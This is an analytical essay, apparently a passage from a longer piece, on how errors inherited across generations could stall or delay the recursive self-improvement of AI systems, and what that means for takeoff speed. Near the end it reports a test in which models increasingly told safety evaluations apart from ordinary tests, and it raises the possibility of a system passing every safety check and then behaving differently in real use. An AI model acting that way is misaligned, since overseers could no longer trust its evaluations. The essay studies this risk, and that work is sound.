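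A system may not need to understand itself completely to keep improving. Engineers routinely improve one part of a large program without understanding the rest. They make more mistakes that way, especially when the parts depend on one another, so a system that no longer fully understood its own design would probably face a gradually rising risk of error rather than a sudden stop.

### Von Neumann's threshold

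Von Neumann proposed a critical size to explain why machine tools make parts simpler than themselves, while living things have had descendants far more complex than their ancestors. He concluded that only machines below this size are limited to building simpler things, and that above it the process can become explosive "if properly arranged". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but he had no precise definition of complexity.

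Von Neumann's claim implies that the danger of degenerating is greatest at the beginning. A system that has improved for 90 generations is presumably well above the threshold, so the claim counts against late failure. His qualification "if properly arranged" allows for a badly designed system to fail above the threshold, but it doesn't explain why the system would fail near the end.

Zhang and colleagues propose a version of the threshold for language models that depends on whether a system can form and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. They find that current models can do this only in part. If they are right about this threshold, it could rise as the system grows, and a system that was once above it could fall below it again, which would be another form of the Munchausen obstacle.

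### Greater ability to find and fix errors

The opposing case is that a more capable system makes fewer mistakes and repairs more of them. Language models have already become much better at finding the decisive error in a failed task. If this improvement continued and the risk of failure per generation fell in equal steps from 2% to 0.02%, fewer than 1% of failures would come in the last ten generations.

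Small improvements in reliability also matter more over a long chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that slightly better single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. In the constant-risk model, cutting the risk per generation from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate over 100 generations from 37% to 90%.

The chain might also be shorter than 100 generations. Turchin argues that a system could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursive improvement, by combining small optimizations to its hardware, learning, code and goals. If 20 generations were enough, 82% of systems would succeed even with a 1% risk of failure in each generation.

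A system that copes better with errors could also hide them. Von Neumann noted that engineers designed the computers of his day to stop at the first error, because a single fault is much easier to locate than several. Living things keep going despite many errors, and he thought this probably required an ability to watch and reorganize themselves. A capable system might likewise work around its faults, which would lower the risk in most generations but also prevent the crashes that would have revealed those faults. If the workarounds eventually failed, many faults could cause trouble at once. This could plausibly make risk rise steeply near the end, but it's speculative, and a system able to work around a fault might well be able to fix it.

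### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The closest data on how risk changes over a long process come from AI agents working on single tasks. The comparison is loose because an agent normally stays the same during a task, while a self-improving system changes with every generation.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. The results fit fairly well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. One would expect this pattern if a task consists of many steps and failing any one of them means failing the task.

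A constant failure rate also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. On long tasks, people did better than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine results from people of different abilities.

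Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had let the failure rate vary during a task. Its parameter k is 1 if the rate is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. An agent with a k of 0.6 that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would complete 6%.

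If agents became less likely to fail as they worked, that would be evidence against late failure. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling average failure rate can't establish this, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 10%. The average risk is 30% in the first hour but about 24% in the second, because the attempts still going are mostly on easier tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

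Zhao tries to avoid the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at one-hour tasks equals the chance of succeeding once at two-hour tasks. If the rate rises as an agent works, two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success, because the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first.

In METR's earlier data release, the runs pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models. In the later release, the runs pointed to a rising rate for three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in that release showed a clear rise. The main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model.

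These results depend on assumptions that Zhao couldn't check, including that a long task is like a short one that lasts longer. The apparent rise might instead mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell the difference.

### Early faults in long tasks

Studies that follow individual errors offer more direct evidence of a delay. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The fault that led to failure typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the symptom appeared after a median gap of another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

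This looks much like the proposed scenario, but part of the delay comes from how Wang and colleagues defined a symptom. They defined it as the point where the team gave its wrong final answer or the run ended, so symptoms were bound to come late. They also used a language model to identify the faults and studied only failed runs. The contradicting evidence suggests that many of these errors were detectable early and that the agents ignored the signs.

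Inherited design choices can also cause more trouble as work continues. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 coding agents built programs and then repeatedly extended their own code to meet new requirements. One task began with a tool for searching Python files and later required support for five more languages. An agent that had written its first version around Python alone would have to rewrite much of it.

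The agents' code passed all the tests of its core functions 64.6% of the time at the first stage and 35.5% at the last. Instructions to write cleaner code improved its initial quality but didn't slow the later decline. Some of the fall in pass rates may have other causes, since later requirements could be harder and Orlanski and colleagues scored every stage after a crash as zero. Even without adjusting for these, the failure rate didn't quite double, and it would have to rise much more steeply for late failure to be typical.

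Models may also make more mistakes because of the ones they have already made. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy per step fell as tasks got longer, even when the researchers gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. This was partly because models erred more often when their context contained their earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. A self-improving system could likewise become more likely to err as old mistakes built up in its records, unless it learned to check those records before relying on them.

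## What would such failures mean for the speed of takeoff?

Unnoticed errors could change the speed of takeoff in four ways. Developers may spend longer testing each generation to keep errors out. They may lose time rolling back a stalled system and redeveloping it. Some projects may never recover, which leaves takeoff to their rivals. And when developers fix an error that has held a system back, the system's ability may jump, so that takeoff comes later but more abruptly than it would have without the error.

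### The time testing takes

Suppose the first generation takes 100 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. (All the numbers in these examples are illustrations, not forecasts.) The first twenty generations take 494 days, and the next twenty take less than six days in total. If developers add a ten-day test to every generation, the first twenty take 694 days, about 40% longer. The next twenty take 206 days instead of about six, and almost all of that time is testing. A fixed testing time therefore slows the end of such a takeoff far more than the start.

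Automated tests get faster with better hardware, but human review and physical experiments mostly don't. Human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, which adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

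Dropping human review would remove that limit but let in more errors. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A company with a close rival might skip review anyway. If the companies that test least also move fastest, the leading project will tend to be one of those most likely to fail.

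### What a rollback costs

Suppose that the system in this example, without the ten-day tests, stalls at generation 20 because of an inherited fault. If its developers go back to generation 5, they have to repeat three quarters of the generations, but these took only 32% of the 494 days because later generations are shorter. If every generation had taken equally long, the repeated ones would have taken 75% of the total time.

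The stalled system could also help with the rebuilding. The last column of the table shows this case, with every generation repeated at the pace the system had reached by generation 20, about a day and a half each.

| Go back from generation 20 to | Time repeated, constant pace | Time repeated, each generation 20% shorter | The same, with the stalled system's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 15 | 25% | 2% | 1.5% |
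| Generation 10 | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Generation 5 | 75% | 32% | 4% |
| The start | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Going back to the start means repeating all of the elapsed time, whether progress was steady or accelerating, unless the system helps redo the work. An early error therefore causes a longer delay than a late one, and the difference is much larger in an accelerating project. Going back ten generations in such a project adds 48 days, and going back another ten adds 446 more.

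The figures in the last column are optimistic. Even if the system's help doesn't reintroduce the fault, the system may not be able to redo its slow early work any faster. If most of generation 1 was spent on training runs that greater skill can't shorten, rebuilding will take far longer than 29 days.

People may lose more time deciding to roll back than rolling back. By generation 20, a month of arguing about whether a plateau means anything takes as long as 21 generations would have. To keep a fast takeoff fast, operators would need to agree in advance how long a plateau must last before they roll back, and probably how far back to go.

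### Five projects with a shared weakness

One project's permanent failure matters less for the speed of takeoff if others are close behind. Suppose five companies each run a self-improving system with a 60% chance of permanent failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 8% (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078).

The projects' failures might not be independent. Suppose a shared cause accounts for half of each project's 60% risk, so there is a 30% chance that it stops all five at once. If it doesn't, each project still has about a 43% chance of failing for its own reasons, which keeps its total risk at 60%. Overall, all five fail 31% of the time, nearly four times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

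Adding more projects does little to reduce the risk from a shared cause. Going from five companies to ten lowers the chance that all of them fail from 8% to 0.6% if failures are independent, but only from 31% to 30% with the shared cause. Adding one project that works differently from the rest would reduce that chance more than adding several that copy the leader.

Different companies' AI systems could easily share a fault, because the companies read the same papers, hire from one another, train on much of the same text and compare their models on the same benchmarks. Experiments have also found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

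A shared cause of failure affects timing less than it affects the chance that every project fails. Suppose the five projects would reach superintelligence six months apart. The chance that at least one gets there within a year of the leader's original date is 78% if failures are independent and 64% if they have a shared cause. From outside, the leading project's failure might therefore look like a short delay. It seems that observers could rule out a shared cause only if a rival then got past the point where the leader stopped.

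### A later but more abrupt takeoff

A fault can stop a system from using improvements without stopping it from finding them. If the line of systems that gains 10% per generation produces a new generation every month, then without a fault it passes 100 times its starting capability in month 49. But if a fault makes the evaluator reject every change after generation 40, the system stalls at about 45 times its starting capability and spends the next twelve months proposing changes and rejecting them.

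At the end of that year, someone repairs the evaluator and runs it again on the rejected changes. If ten of them each add 10% and their gains compound, the system goes from 45 to 117 in a single generation. It passes the hundredfold mark in month 53, four months later than the healthy system, but it climbs from 45 to 100 in one month instead of nine. Observers would have seen no progress for a year, followed by superintelligence within a month.

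Changes that the system proposed separately may overlap or conflict. If only five of the ten work together, the jump takes it to 73, which is still a lot for one month. The evaluator may also have been right to reject some of the changes, so a hurried developer who adopts the whole backlog could introduce new errors along with the improvements.

Computing power can also accumulate while a system is stuck. If a company's supply of chips doubles every year, a system fixed three years after it stalls will have eight times as much hardware to run on.

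Whether fixing the fault causes a jump in capability depends on where the fault is. Repairing an evaluator can cause one because it releases work that already exists. A system stuck in a dead end like design A has no such backlog, because the better design still needs years of development. It would recover at an ordinary pace, or fairly quickly if the old system helped. So until someone finds the fault, a long plateau isn't enough to predict whether a jump will follow.

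### Growth models and where errors fit in

Most writing on takeoff speed, including Yudkowsky's distinction between "fizzle", "combust" and "explode", is about how much each improvement helps with the next one. In a simple model without bugs, each gain in ability leads to another gain k times as large. If the first gain is 10 points and k is 0.5, the gains shrink and never total more than 20 points. If k is 1, the system gains 10 points every generation. If k is 1.5, it gains more than 1,100 points in ten generations.

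Forethought's 2025 work on a "software intelligence explosion" gives a more precise account of whether AI systems could improve their own software fast enough to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to software quality, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. With r at 2, each doubling of software quality takes about 71% as long as the one before. With r at 0.5, each takes twice as long, so if the first takes a year, the third takes four.

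An r below 1 describes diminishing returns rather than errors, but errors can be added to the model. A fault that wastes half of all research would make every doubling take twice as long but leave r unchanged, so a system that was accelerating would still accelerate. Acceleration can stop if the wasted share grows as the software becomes more complex. With r at 1.2, it stops once the useful share of research falls by about 11% with each doubling of the software. With r at 2, the useful share can fall by up to 29% per doubling. The further r is above 1, the faster the useful share can fall before acceleration stops. The model doesn't cover a breakdown, which would end the growth whatever r is.

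According to METR, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. The second question is again about the size of returns.

The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, sets out a series of milestones. For each one, it estimates how long people would need to reach the next without AI's help, and how many times faster AI makes the work. The multiplier for the last milestone is 2,000, at which one day would bring about five and a half years of progress. The forecast for that milestone is April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100, which is wide enough to allow for almost any kind of stall. Since December 2025, the forecast has carried a warning that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate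 conclusively.

#### Lambert's friction

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, comes closest to including errors. He lists three assumptions behind a runaway loop: the loop is closed, so models can keep producing better models; each model brings larger improvements than the last; and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to weaken all three, so that AI becomes central to its own development but progress is closer to linear than exponential.

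One of Lambert's reasons is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He writes that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. An agent that improved the number but made the model worse at other tasks would have introduced a silent error, although Lambert doesn't discuss how such an error would affect later generations.

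He also says that loss and repetition increase as developers put more computing power and agents into a problem. That would be the growing waste in the model above, which can end an acceleration. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake", a form of diminishing returns, from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert's friction would slow the loop gradually, rather than leave it unaffected for forty generations and then stop it.

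#### Naam's estimate

In a 2026 guest post on the blog *Noahpinion*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is treated as a multiplier like k, then k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and a first gain of 10 points grows to a total of between 11.1 and 12.5 points before the effect dies out.

Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. The first is AI that makes human researchers more productive. The next three are increasingly autonomous but still have diminishing returns, and the fifth is a runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first two, no clear evidence of the third and none of the fourth. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

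Part of his evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real research. By his reading of OpenAI's internal data, its models finished research tasks without help 80% of the time only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long, at that success rate. Even on tasks of under 15 minutes, the models needed human help 14% of the time.

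This is good evidence that a fully autonomous loop wasn't running in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about future progress. Naam's figures stop in July, and OpenAI later reported that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled between March and October. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

His argument doesn't depend on inherited errors, and if he is right, they matter less for takeoff. A self-improvement loop that can't sustain itself will level off anyway, and a hidden error would only make it level off sooner. The errors matter most if the loop would otherwise lead to runaway improvement.

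### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence that the loop has started to speed up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks on it, holding around 15 interviews and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express, scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

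Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggests two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

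Scores can also rise quickly for reasons that don't last. When Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the trend earlier in the year, Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging. Anthropic might also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which brings future gains forward but can't continue at the same rate. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration it measured.

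Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a highly uncertain estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. People were still in charge of the work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Employees using the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

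METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stall progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Outsiders can do little to check the conclusion. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the cuts included the analysis of several bottlenecks.

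Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts partly by arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. Such secrecy might also stop a method with a hidden fault from spreading to rival projects, but it would stop warnings about the fault from reaching them too.

METR's finding covers tasks with a clear definition of success. According to Infobae, METR gives this as one reason it may have overstated the acceleration, and another is that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* illustrates how far such tasks might be from less clearly defined work. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of a class of software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the results are easy and cheap to check. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated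 AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from the assessment leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. But one doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI assistance could double the pace of research once and then add little more. That would fit Naam's argument. The doubling is harder to reconcile with Lambert's expectation of a nearly straight line, though he was describing how the next few years will look in retrospect, and seven months is too short to settle that.

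### Smooth progress before a stall

A year of fast progress is evidence against a constant risk of failure, because a project that was in danger in every generation would probably have failed by now. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a project carries no risk and that it carries a 5% risk of failure in every generation. After 20 generations without a failure, they should lower the probability of the risky possibility from 50% to about 26%.

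The same 20 generations of smooth progress don't change the odds of a fault that has no effect until generation 40, because progress up to that point would be just as smooth with the fault as without it. In the error-load example, someone who looked only at the scores at generation 15 would have had no reason to prefer the system that later levelled off safely to the one whose evaluator was about to fail.

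Real projects also provide few generations from which to estimate the risk of failure. If a company has trained ten successive models without a serious failure, the risk per model could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that the risk is the same for every model, which is in doubt.

METR's search for bottlenecks doesn't rule out an inherited fault. It looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data over the next 12 months, and an inherited fault isn't a shortage of any of these. The fault might eventually slow algorithmic progress, but only after it had started to do harm. At twice the earlier speed, 12 months would bring roughly as much progress as two years did before, and the harm could easily start later than that.

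An index built on well-specified tasks is also poorly suited to detecting faults in anything else. If an early choice had damaged the models' judgment about which research directions to pursue, the index could keep rising on gains in coding and mathematics without revealing the damage. This isn't evidence that current models have such a fault, but the index would look much the same if they did.

### The danger of a stalled system

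A system that stops short of superintelligence can still do enormous harm. AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, according to The Indian Express, and those agents were far less capable than the system in the example above that stalls at generation 40. Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's post, doubts that the argument over a runaway loop matters much in practice, because he thinks ordinary progress will probably make AI strongly superhuman in most respects anyway.

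A system's influence can keep growing after its abilities stall. Developers can run more copies of it every year and connect it to more of the economy. If the number of copies doubles annually, there will be 32 times as many after a five-year plateau. Rivals would also have time to catch up or steal the system. If the fault that stopped the improvement also affects how the system behaves, every copy has that fault, and the more widely the system is used, the more damage the fault does if its symptoms appear late.

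Operators may also misjudge a stalled system's safety. METR summarizes a test from November 2026 in which recent models were increasingly able to tell safety evaluations from ordinary capability tests, often because something about the setting looked fake. A system could stall for years, pass every safety test in that time, and still behave differently in real use.

Still, a plateau gives researchers time to study a very capable system that isn't changing, and governments time to catch up. Anthropic argues that if systems can fully build their own successors, securing them, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour matters much more. A stall would leave more time for that work. How much it helps depends on whether people use the time, and a long plateau might persuade them that there is no hurry.

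Forecasts made during a stall could be badly wrong if the stall ends in a jump in progress. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that a burst of rapid progress might come just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and alignment techniques stop working. It recommends that companies watch for early signs by tracking whether software progress is speeding up, testing whether AI can do hard research tasks alone, and measuring how much AI helps their employees.

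Those checks should work for an acceleration that builds up gradually. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to METR's assessment, gives an example of their use. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

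A system held back by an old error would give no warning that it was about to speed up. Until developers repaired the error, progress would be flat and every measure of speed would be reassuring. It is safer to check before making the repair. Developers could estimate how many previously rejected improvements the repair would allow, apply them to an isolated copy a few at a time, and test that copy before changing the working system.
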